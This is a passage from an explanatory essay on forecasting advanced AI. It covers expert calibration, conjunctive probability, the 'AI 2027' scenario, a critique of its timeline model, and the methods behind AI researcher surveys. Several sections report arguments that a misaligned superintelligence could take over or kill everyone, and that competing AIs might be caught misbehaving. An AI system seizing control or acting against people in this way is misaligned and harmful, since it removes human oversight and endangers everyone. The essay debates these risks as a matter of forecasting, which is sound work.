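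Most senders didn't lie when they gave a number, but many were willing to exaggerate with words. Someone who knows the chance is 61% may feel dishonest saying "66%", but can say "probable" and let the listener imagine a higher figure. When senders could choose between an exact percentage and a ten-point interval, those with a reason to persuade were 30 percentage points more likely to choose the interval. This suggests they wanted imprecision, whether in words or numbers. Receivers didn't allow for this enough. Words moved their guesses further from the truth than numbers did, and they remained largely naive even when they knew what the sender stood to gain.

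Listeners can't reliably tell whether an expert is honest from how exact or vague her forecast is. An expert who wants to be hired may gain by giving more digits and sounding more certain, while one who wants to change people's minds without telling an outright lie may prefer a vague word like "probable".

The wish to impress an audience doesn't explain all overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed over 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, although their work gives them strong reasons to judge uncertainty well. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Such brief training would be unlikely to help people who were exaggerating on purpose, so many of the officials were probably honestly mistaken.

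Holding experts to account can also make them too cautious. Friedman and colleagues mention a study by Mandel and Barnes, who checked a large number of real intelligence estimates and found them underconfident on the whole. An analyst who expects blame for a confident error, but no credit for a confident success, has an incentive to hedge. The surveys and the real estimates involved different people and tasks, so this may not be why the results differ. But the incentive is a reason to score all of an expert's forecasts instead of reacting only to her misses. If she believes that an event has a 90% chance and says "60%", her expected Brier loss doubles from 0.09 to 0.18, which a manager who notices only confident errors would miss.

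## Predicting that something will happen, when, and by what path

Most forecasts about AI contain several claims, and a forecaster may have good reason to be sure of one and unsure of the rest. An economist might be 95% sure that AI systems will one day write all the software at the companies that make them, but have only a rough idea of the decade and no idea which company will get there first or how. If she hedges all three claims because she is unsure of when and how it will happen, she withholds something she knows, but she is overconfident if she states them all as firmly as the first.

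You can have good reason to predict that something will happen without being able to predict when or by what path. If you drop an ice cube into a glass of hot water, you can be sure that it will melt, although nobody can predict where a given molecule will be ten minutes later. You don't need to know the path, because practically every way the molecules could move ends with the ice melted. The timing is harder to predict than the outcome but easier than the path. Physicists know how fast heat flows into ice, so someone who knows the size of the cube and the temperature of the water can work out roughly how many minutes it will take, but you don't need to know either to be sure that the ice will melt.

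We can therefore predict the end state safely when almost all paths lead there, but much less safely when only some do. If somebody might take the ice out and put it back in the freezer, we can't predict the end state without predicting what that person will do.

### The cost of each added step

A story about the path can never be more likely than its ending, and each added step lowers its probability, as in Carlsmith's chain of six conditions. A story in eight steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened, has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. This table shows how quickly the probability falls:

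| Probability of each step, given those before | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% |

An eight-step story about a technology that doesn't exist yet is more likely than not only if each step is about 92% likely. Few people are that sure of all eight steps.

Sceptics can misuse this arithmetic by multiplying the chances of each step considered on its own. The calculation needs the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, which is often much higher. Suppose there is an 80% chance that investors keep paying for larger data centres, and that all eight steps happen if they do and none happens if they don't. Each step on its own then has an 80% chance, and multiplying the eight chances gives 17%, but the chance that all eight happen is 80%.

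An ending can be likely even if each story that leads to it is unlikely. If five different stories lead to the same ending, only one of them can come true, and each has a 17% chance, then the ending has a chance of about 85%. In an early blog post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a habit that helps with this. He tries to ask whether anything rules out each possibility, rather than asking what will happen. He warned that being specific at all can bias a forecaster, and he recommended picturing more than one way the future could go. Some conclusions seemed unavoidable to him, but he thought these should be relatively rare.

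### Easy calls and hard calls

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone uses anything like current methods to build artificial superintelligence (AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task), it will kill everyone on Earth. In the introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", they explain why they are so sure of this while claiming to know so little else.

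In passages quoted in *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that one relatively easy kind of prediction is to notice that the laws of physics allow something and predict that someone will eventually do it. Predicting exactly when has "historically proven to be a much harder problem". They don't claim to know what the headlines about AI will be in two or ten years, or whether humanity has ten years left. But they think that enough background knowledge and careful reasoning can make it easy to predict what happens to everyone if somebody builds superintelligence "anytime soon".

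Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples, an ice cube and a lottery ticket. In the lottery passage, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, everyone can be confident that you won't win because nobody knows how you will pick your numbers or which numbers will come up. Adler notes in his review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim in their book that superintelligence will come soon, that they know what technique will produce it, or that they know the steps by which it would outwit people. Small changes in the world could drastically alter the answers to those questions.

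Yudkowsky and Soares defend their refusal to give dates on the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* They give the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first foresaw nuclear chain reactions and who wrote a letter in 1939 warning the United States about nuclear weapons. Szilard could not have added that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years, though that would have been useful. They also point to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the estimated arrival of the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. They conclude that governments have to act without a date, because a reliable one may never come in time.

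Szilard's case supports the distinction, but it doesn't show that we can ignore timing altogether. If everyone knew that superintelligence was at least 200 years away, few people would support an emergency ban. Yudkowsky and Soares need a substantial probability that it will come within decades, and they argue for this by listing times when progress surprised forecasters. Their forecast can still cover a wide range of dates, so they don't need to say whether it will be 2029 or 2041.

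### Can a broad claim be too confident?

"Everyone dies" gives no date or method, so it avoids details that would make it less likely to be true. It is still extreme because it implies a probability close to 100%. The reviewer in *Book Review*, who agrees with most of the book, would add "probably" before "dies". This would change only how often a claim of this kind could turn out false. The date and method would remain unspecified, and the recommended policy would stay the same.

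Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that their confidence comes from uncertainty, just as someone who can't predict the winning lottery numbers can be confident that a given ticket will lose. They say nobody can predict what a mature AI would want, and that its preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. They also think humans would rarely be the best means to whatever it wanted, so they expect almost every possibility to end badly for us. If they are right, not knowing what the AI would want strengthens their prediction.

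We can count lottery tickets, and people have watched many ice cubes melt, but nobody has a comparable count of the ways a superintelligence might turn out. The lottery comparison also assumes that nobody can influence the draw. If AI developers could learn from weaker systems and correct their mistakes, the possible outcomes would no longer resemble tickets drawn at random.

Several critics therefore object that the predicted outcome depends on the path. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, most researchers who worry about an AI takeover are much less convinced that a single AI would quickly become able to defeat all of humanity. Even the proponents of "AI 2027", a scenario many consider extreme, expect several competing AIs to become more capable over years, which would give people chances to catch them misbehaving. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*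 argues that the case depends on some radical break between today's AI and superintelligence. Without one, the commenter thinks the conclusion may be plausible but doesn't see why it would be certain.

The philosopher Will MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, which he calls "high, but not extremely high". In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he asks how anyone can be so confident that everything people might do beforehand, including work done with advanced AI, will fail to prevent one. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris adds that weaker claims would justify many of the policies MIRI wants, and that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* instead emphasises a much stronger claim that it fails to support.

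Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that critics are entitled to attack the claim the book puts first. But he thinks agreeing on whether the risk is 20–50% or higher matters far less than agreeing on points such as whether AI companies are behaving irresponsibly and whether governments should be ready to halt development. He has a good argument for drastic action at 30%, but it gives no reason to believe 95%, which needs its own evidence. Whether anyone can justify a probability for such an event is a separate problem, since there is no record to check it against.

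### "AI 2027" and its early date

Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to give dates or steps, but the AI Futures Project gave both in "AI 2027", published in April 2025. The project is a small research organisation led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. "AI 2027" is a month-by-month story, written up by the blogger Scott Alexander, with five research appendices and computer code. Nearly a million people visited its website within weeks.

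In the story, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. The team defined this as an AI that can do the job of an AI researcher 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. Such systems speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows before the end of the year. AI then automates the whole economy within a year or two, and whether it kills everyone depends on what governments do. The team called predicting all this impossible and compared it to predicting the course of a third world war.

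None of them thought 2027 was the median year. Kokotajlo's median was around 2028 when they published, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The most likely year can be earlier than the median because a project can run late in more ways than it can run early. Suppose a laboratory would finish in 2027 if nothing went wrong, but faces five independent possible setbacks, each of which has a 15% chance of happening and would delay it by a year. The chance of no setbacks is 0.85⁵, or 44%, and the chance of exactly one is 39%. So 2027 is the most likely single year (the mode), but the laboratory will probably finish later, and the median is 2028. A step-by-step story tends to follow the modal path, because each setback is unlikely and the author has no particular reason to include it.

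Lifland has also given a more mundane reason for the 2027 date, which was Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Kokotajlo later moved his median, but changing the date in a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. The scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and the others considered 2027 plausible enough. Lifland sees nothing wrong with using a modal year if it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors say what they are doing.

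Some readers thought a later year in the title, such as 2029, would have been more prudent, since people may dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes quietly. Others replied that it is reasonable to warn people about a serious danger that could come early, even if the chance of that is below 50%. Both sides have a point, but readers can't tell from a single year in a title whether it is a best estimate or a warning about an early possibility.

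### How the timeline model worked

In one of the appendices, the forecasters estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. Their simpler method used measurements by METR, a research organisation that compares AI systems with people on programming tasks. An AI has an "80% time horizon" of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a human an hour. METR had found that this horizon was growing exponentially. The forecasters started from 15 minutes in early 2025, assumed the horizon would double in the next 4.5 months, and estimated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set this threshold at tasks that take a person ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months.

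They gave roughly 40% probability to an exponential curve, on which every doubling takes equally long, and another 40% or so to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the second curve, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. The total time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This table gives the time to each threshold, counting 2,000 working hours to a year:

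| Threshold | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | about 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | about 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinitely long tasks | infinitely many | never | 45 months |

The forecasters added some months for the coder to become cheap. They then shortened the predicted time on both curves because they assumed better AI would speed up AI research. To allow for uncertainty, they ran the simulation many times, varying most of the inputs.

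The forecasters preferred a more complicated method, "benchmarks and gaps". They first estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks also prepared by METR. From there they used the time-horizon curves up to a lower threshold, then added their direct estimates of how long the remaining obstacles would take. Their central estimates for these obstacles came to about two years.

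### What the critic found

The most thorough criticism came from titotal (2025), a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* objects first to the shape of the superexponential curve, which reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting point. Beyond that, the equation gives meaningless results. When one internet user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for the superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. The change requires about 36 extra doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, these would take 13 years, but on the superexponential curve they add only about 15 months to the time needed to reach Jurkovic's threshold.

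Small changes in how fast the doubling time shrinks have a large effect on the forecast. The time to infinity is the first doubling time divided by the rate of shrinkage, so a first doubling time of 4.5 months gives 90 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, 45 months if it is 10% shorter, and 30 months if it is 15% shorter. The original simulation fixed this rate at 10% in every run, as if the forecasters knew it exactly, so its ranges were too narrow to reflect their uncertainty.

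The forecasters' main reason for the curve was that each further increase in task length might require fewer new skills. Going from week-long tasks to year-long ones might be about half as hard as going from an hour to a week. titotal doubted this, because current AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. An amateur can get through a week's programming by copying examples, but a year-long project takes experience. Nobody had tested who was right, and the answer changes the forecast by years.

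The curves also fitted past data poorly. When titotal ran the assumed speed-up of research backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI tools made progress on algorithms only 3–30% faster. METR's series had just eleven points, and several quite different curves could pass close to them. One version of the superexponential curve predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, while another accelerating curve, which matched the data equally well, predicted a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, without endorsing any of them:

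| Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The superexponential curve of "AI 2027", with faster research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues at a steady rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run rate continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | never | never |

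Later measurements have ruled out some of these curves. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the 80% horizon had reached three hours by April 2026, and that his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track. The first two curves were far too fast, since they required a horizon of at least 1.5 months by mid-year. METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months was too slow, since it would have given only about one hour by April.

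We can't tell from the same measurements whether the doublings are getting shorter. Growing from 15 minutes to three hours takes about 16 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months, and about 14 months if the first takes 4.5 months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last. It actually took about 14 months, but measurement error could easily account for the two-month difference. The two curves only separate clearly later, when it would be too late to use them for planning.

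In the preferred method, the simulation used each forecaster's own judgement of when AI would match the best humans, entered as a range of dates. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The appendix also showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which suggested a date between early 2026 and early 2027, but the simulation didn't use that result. A reader could easily have thought that the simulation's dates came from the data.

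### What the authors answered and changed

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked their critic and paid a $500 reward for finding the errors. In their reply under *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, they agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the typical course of their model. They dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve and promised to explain that even their "exponential" case speeds up once AI helps with research.

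They did not accept the main conclusion. They argued that no one can predict advanced AI by extending well-tested trends alone, so forecasters should include important factors even when they have to estimate them by intuition. They called their model the "least bad" available. Lifland also defended the superexponential curve, arguing that the step from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than the step from one-day to ten-day tasks. They said that someone who rejected this curve but accepted the rest of the model would still get a probability above 10% for a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

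Lifland was already revising the model when the critique appeared. The new version treated the rate of shrinkage as uncertain, allowed the superexponential growth to start later, and represented AI's effect on research in more detail. Its two methods gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, about two years later than before with Lifland's own inputs, and a 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027. titotal welcomed the added uncertainty but thought the new complications needed evidence too.

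Other readers disagreed about how closely such a model should match past data. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* judges that titotal demanded too close a fit in several places. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique, and its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. A close fit to eleven data points wouldn't have established the forecast, since curves that fit equally well gave forecasts that differed by years. But a curve that doesn't fit past data needs other support, and here that support was mostly the forecasters' intuition.

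### Grading the scenario

"AI 2027" gave dates and quantities, so people can compare it with events. Its authors did this for 2025 and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its revenue forecast was too low. The authors expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

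We can translate these percentages into dates. The story takes 23 months to get from publication to the superhuman coder. At 65% of that pace it would take 35 months, which leads to March 2028. At 70–90%, the coder would arrive between the middle of 2027 and early 2028. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's own median for an "automated coder", roughly an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company, was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. Medians can be later than a simple projection because they allow for setbacks that haven't happened yet. (The two milestones also have different definitions, so the dates aren't strictly comparable.)

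That the scenario scored well for its first year and a half is evidence about the trend, but much weaker evidence about its later predictions. Many people who expect AI to level off in 2028, or to remain under human control, could have predicted similar revenue and benchmark scores for 2026. The early steps were also the easiest to predict, since they mostly extended trends already visible. The claims that made the scenario famous concern what happens after AI takes over AI research, and they remain untested.

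### Does detail help readers or mislead them?

Supporters of detailed scenarios say that detail exposes a forecast to criticism, and the history of "AI 2027" supports this. A critic found the weak points in the model because the authors had published their code, and readers can check the revenue figure because the scenario gave a month for it. No one could have detected a mistake in a forecast that said only that AI "could transform the economy before long." Lifland also argues that publishing a flawed model lets others see where an estimate comes from and improve on it.

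But the same detail can make a forecast look better supported than it is. Listeners often take exact figures as a sign of expertise, and many people who saw the graphs never read the assumptions behind them. One commenter on the critique got the impression that the forecasters had tuned the technical details to fit their intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent, and he agreed that the number of adjustable inputs was a reason for distrust. He hesitated to add a prominent warning because he feared that some readers would then dismiss a model he considers informative. titotal objects most strongly to people making major life decisions based on such a model, and reports having seen this happen.

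Some critics argue that a bad formal model can be worse than none. One cites the economist Paul Samuelson, who predicted that the Soviet Union's output would overtake that of the United States. Not every flawed model is worse than none, but the example suggests that being the best available isn't enough to make a model worth using. If its errors are large, direct observation may be a better guide.

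A scenario can be easy to check but of little use for measuring calibration, because it has no probabilities attached. If the superhuman coder hasn't arrived by the end of March 2027, the scenario will be wrong on that point, but this won't show that its authors were overconfident, since they never said arrival by then was more likely than not. Lifland's revised model gives a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, which can be scored. If none exists by then, the Brier loss will be 0.06 for a forecast of 25% and 0.16 for one of 40%. If one does exist, the losses will be 0.56 and 0.36. Scenario authors could keep the story and make their forecasts scorable by printing a probability beside each major event.

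Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend a more limited use for such forecasts. Language models, under human direction, did most of the work on their report for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. They advise governments to use AI forecasts to organise scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Planners would still have the detail they need to prepare, without having to believe the predicted date. They also want people outside the AI companies to test influential forecasting models, vary their assumptions and compare their predictions with results.

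### The case for a wide range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should have broad "timelines" for transformative AI, rather than short or long ones. He means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His first reason for broad timelines is that well-informed people disagree widely about when such AI will come. Someone who adopts a narrow range has to assume that nearly everyone whose estimate falls outside it is mistaken, including people who know things she doesn't.

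Ord's second reason is that experts' own ranges are wide, even for experts whom the public associates with a single year. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord points out that "four years" would be a poor summary, because most people would take it to mean "between three and five years".

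Ord's own median forecast is 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. He divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms and gets a 28% chance of such AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would be unprepared in almost two cases out of three.

His argument from disagreement has limits. Experts may share the same mistake, in which case even a range that covers all their views could be too narrow. Some may also have much better evidence than others, and giving everyone equal weight then discards information. Another common objection is that anyone can avoid being wrong by widening their range. By the interval score, an 80% range of 2027–2031 scores better than one of 2027–2050 if the event comes by 2032, and worse if it comes later. Someone with good evidence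 for an early date should use the narrow range, but it is a gamble for anyone else.

Ord argues that wide uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive doesn't entitle people to pick whichever date they like. He compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also thinks governments can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, since it may last until the AI arrives. He wants them to do more to prepare for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk should also start some projects that take years to have an effect. A book, for example, needs about five years. He sees roughly a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come sooner than that, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

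One reader accepts the wide range of dates but would still focus on the early ones. He gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and argues that preparing for that case has more effect because fewer people are working on it and less will have changed by then. He disagrees with Ord mainly about where effort does the most good, so they could assign the same probabilities to the dates and still choose different projects.

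Wide distributions are hard to explain to people who want a year. A reader told Ord that his friends find it pathetically vague when he says "it could well be between 2030 and 2040". Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the dates by which the forecaster thinks the event is 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened. Three dates take little longer to say than one, and people could later check each against the forecaster's other predictions.

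## What a survey's median year for advanced AI means

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask each person for several dates or probabilities, but news reports tend to give a single year. A typical headline is PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The year comes from a survey of 2,778 researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023, but it did not ask them which year they thought most likely. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2047 is the year by which the combined answers give an even chance that machines could do everything people do.

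The forecast behind the median year of 2047 is very wide. It gives a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2027. It doesn't reach 80% until 2110, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the same data. The researchers may be wrong, but their combined forecast is not overconfident about the year, though it looks that way when a headline gives only the median.

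### How the year is made

AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. It asked half of those who replied for the years by which they thought the chance of advanced AI would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for three set dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, rising from 0% towards 100% over time. They averaged these curves for each future year, and the headline year is the one in which the average reaches 50%.

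Here is an invented example with three researchers:

| | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Second researcher | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Third researcher | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Average | 20% | 50% | 72% |

The headline would be "Experts expect advanced AI by 2050", although one of the three experts has a median year of 2035 and another thinks it probably won't arrive until after 2080.

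Averaging probabilities keeps extreme answers from moving the median year very far. If the third researcher saw no chance before 3000, the median would move only about six years later, because she had put the chance by 2050 at only 10%. But the average could not rise above 67% before 3000, so the 80% point would move centuries later. This probably explains why one of the real forecasts, discussed below, reaches 80% only in 2843. Averaging the years themselves would work badly, because a few extreme answers can dominate the result. When AI Impacts asked for the number of years until an even chance, the middle answer was 20 and the average was 1,310.

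Another method takes the middle probability for each year instead of the average. In the example this gives 10%, 50% and 90%, so the median year is still 2050 but the group seems much surer of it. Adamczewski finds the same pattern in the real data. He uses the middle probability himself, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. How narrow a group's forecast looks therefore depends partly on which method the analyst chooses.

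The choice of curve matters less. Grace and colleagues used a type that can't always pass through three points, which badly distorted some answers. For example, one person's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. One question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is when they will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. This table shows the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

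| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. (It gives 2059 rather than 2060 for the 2022 survey.)

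AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to one group being more optimistic than the other. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but the questions did differ in other ways. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupation question, people had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have led them to give later dates.

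It also matters whether people fill in years or probabilities. In 2023, people who gave years for the task question put the even chance 17 years ahead, in 2040, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years ahead, in 2057. The published 2047 lies between the two. The raw answers that Adamczewski reports show the same effect, which is even larger for occupations. These are the middle answers to each question:

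| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 40 or 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20 years | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| All occupations | 70 years | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

Asking people about a date 40 or 50 years away may remind them that progress could take that long, as an answer option covering late dates would. Nobody has tested this explanation on these surveys.

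Grace and colleagues also used a less direct method. They asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The middle projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the task question than to the 93 from the occupation question. This somewhat supports the earlier dates, but it assumes that progress is steady and that people can judge what fraction of the work is done.

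If similar questions give answers 69 years apart, many respondents probably don't have a settled view of the date. Their forecasts have little resilience, since a few minutes of thinking about surgeons might move them by decades. Readers rarely learn this, because most writers quote only the date for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh gave both.

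Changes between surveys are better evidence than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost the same. In 2023, even the respondents who gave probabilities, whose answers implied later dates, expected machines to master all tasks sooner than the whole 2022 sample had. So opinion did shift between 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and 2023. The size of the shift is harder to determine, because the date for all tasks moved 13 years and the date for all occupations moved 48, but the dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved by one year on average.

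The 2042 figure needs further qualification. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, about 10% of people replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. The answers were 21 months old when they were published. The low response rate is less of a problem than it sounds, because the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and 95% of people who answered one question reached the end, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. People with a first degree from Asia were less likely to reply and tended to expect human-level AI earlier, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

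### Different definitions of general AI

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed a date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had forecast the first and 1,900 the second. The later date is for a harder test, which includes tasks for a robot. A journalist could truthfully write that Metaculus forecasters expect AGI in 2028 or in 2032, and readers who saw both reports would wrongly think one was out of date.

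Under a loose enough definition of AGI, some experts think it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a small Cybernews survey of 103 researchers. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% said AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years, more than a decade before 2042, the year AI Impacts got when it asked about every task.

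Definitions don't explain all the differences between surveys. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others about a form of AGI that leaves out physical work and may cost up to five times as much as human labour. Both conditions make it easier to reach than AI Impacts' version, in which machines must do every task more cheaply than people. Yet the panel's median year was 2050, eight years later than AI Impacts' 2042. The panel's definition is stricter in other respects, because the system must be on sale and must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the two surveys also asked different people, and Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training looking at the same data often disagree widely about dates even when they share a definition.

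### "2050", if it happens before 2100

The panel's median year of 2050 is also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute then asked the experts when this would happen, assuming it happened before 2100. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

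To get the chance of AGI by 2050, we have to multiply the two:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

So the panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%. They also imply about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, probably around 2057. The superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047, so they gave roughly a 40% chance by then.

These figures are approximate because 80% and 50% are medians across people, and the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. In this invented panel of three, the medians are the same as the real ones:

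| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panellist | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Second panellist | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Third panellist | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median panellist's chance by 2050 is 50%. If we paired the same answers differently, that chance could be as low as 20%. The multiplication is exactly right when the people who are surest of AGI this century also expect it soonest. That seems likely to be roughly true of the real panel, so 40% is a reasonable estimate, though we would need the individual answers to confirm it.

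AI Impacts' date for tasks is also conditional, because respondents had to assume that no major disruption would hold up science. Someone who gives a 50% chance by 2042 on that assumption, but also sees a 10% chance that a war or a ban will prevent it, should give an overall chance of 45%.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

Individual researchers are usually unsure of the date. In the 2023 survey, the median answers were 5 years until a 10% chance that machines master every task, 20 years until a 50% chance, and 50 years until a 90% chance. These imply an 80% range from 2028 to 2073. *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It separately gives an even chance that AI will actually be doing half of that work less than ten years after AGI arrives.

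Researchers also disagree with one another. About 15% of those who gave years thought the chance of machines mastering every task would reach 50% within seven years, and another 15% thought that would take at least fifty years. Averaging the curves mixes this disagreement with each person's own uncertainty. Suppose one expert is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain of 2070. The average of their curves stays at 50% from 2030 to 2070, which looks like a modest forecast, even though at least one of them is extremely overconfident.

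Adamczewski read the curves fitted to people's forecasts about occupations at 2080 or 2100, and found that many showed a probability near 0% and many others near 100%. If two such groups were equally large, their average Brier score would be about 0.5 whatever happened, twice as bad as if everyone had said 50%. A combined forecast can therefore be better calibrated than most of the individual forecasts in it. Very few respondents may hold a view close to the median year of 2116.

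In the graphs that Grace and colleagues published, the narrow band around the combined curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average. It would narrow further with more respondents, even if they disagreed as much as before. Readers could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion, but a band containing 95% of individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

### Are experts' dates any better than other people's?

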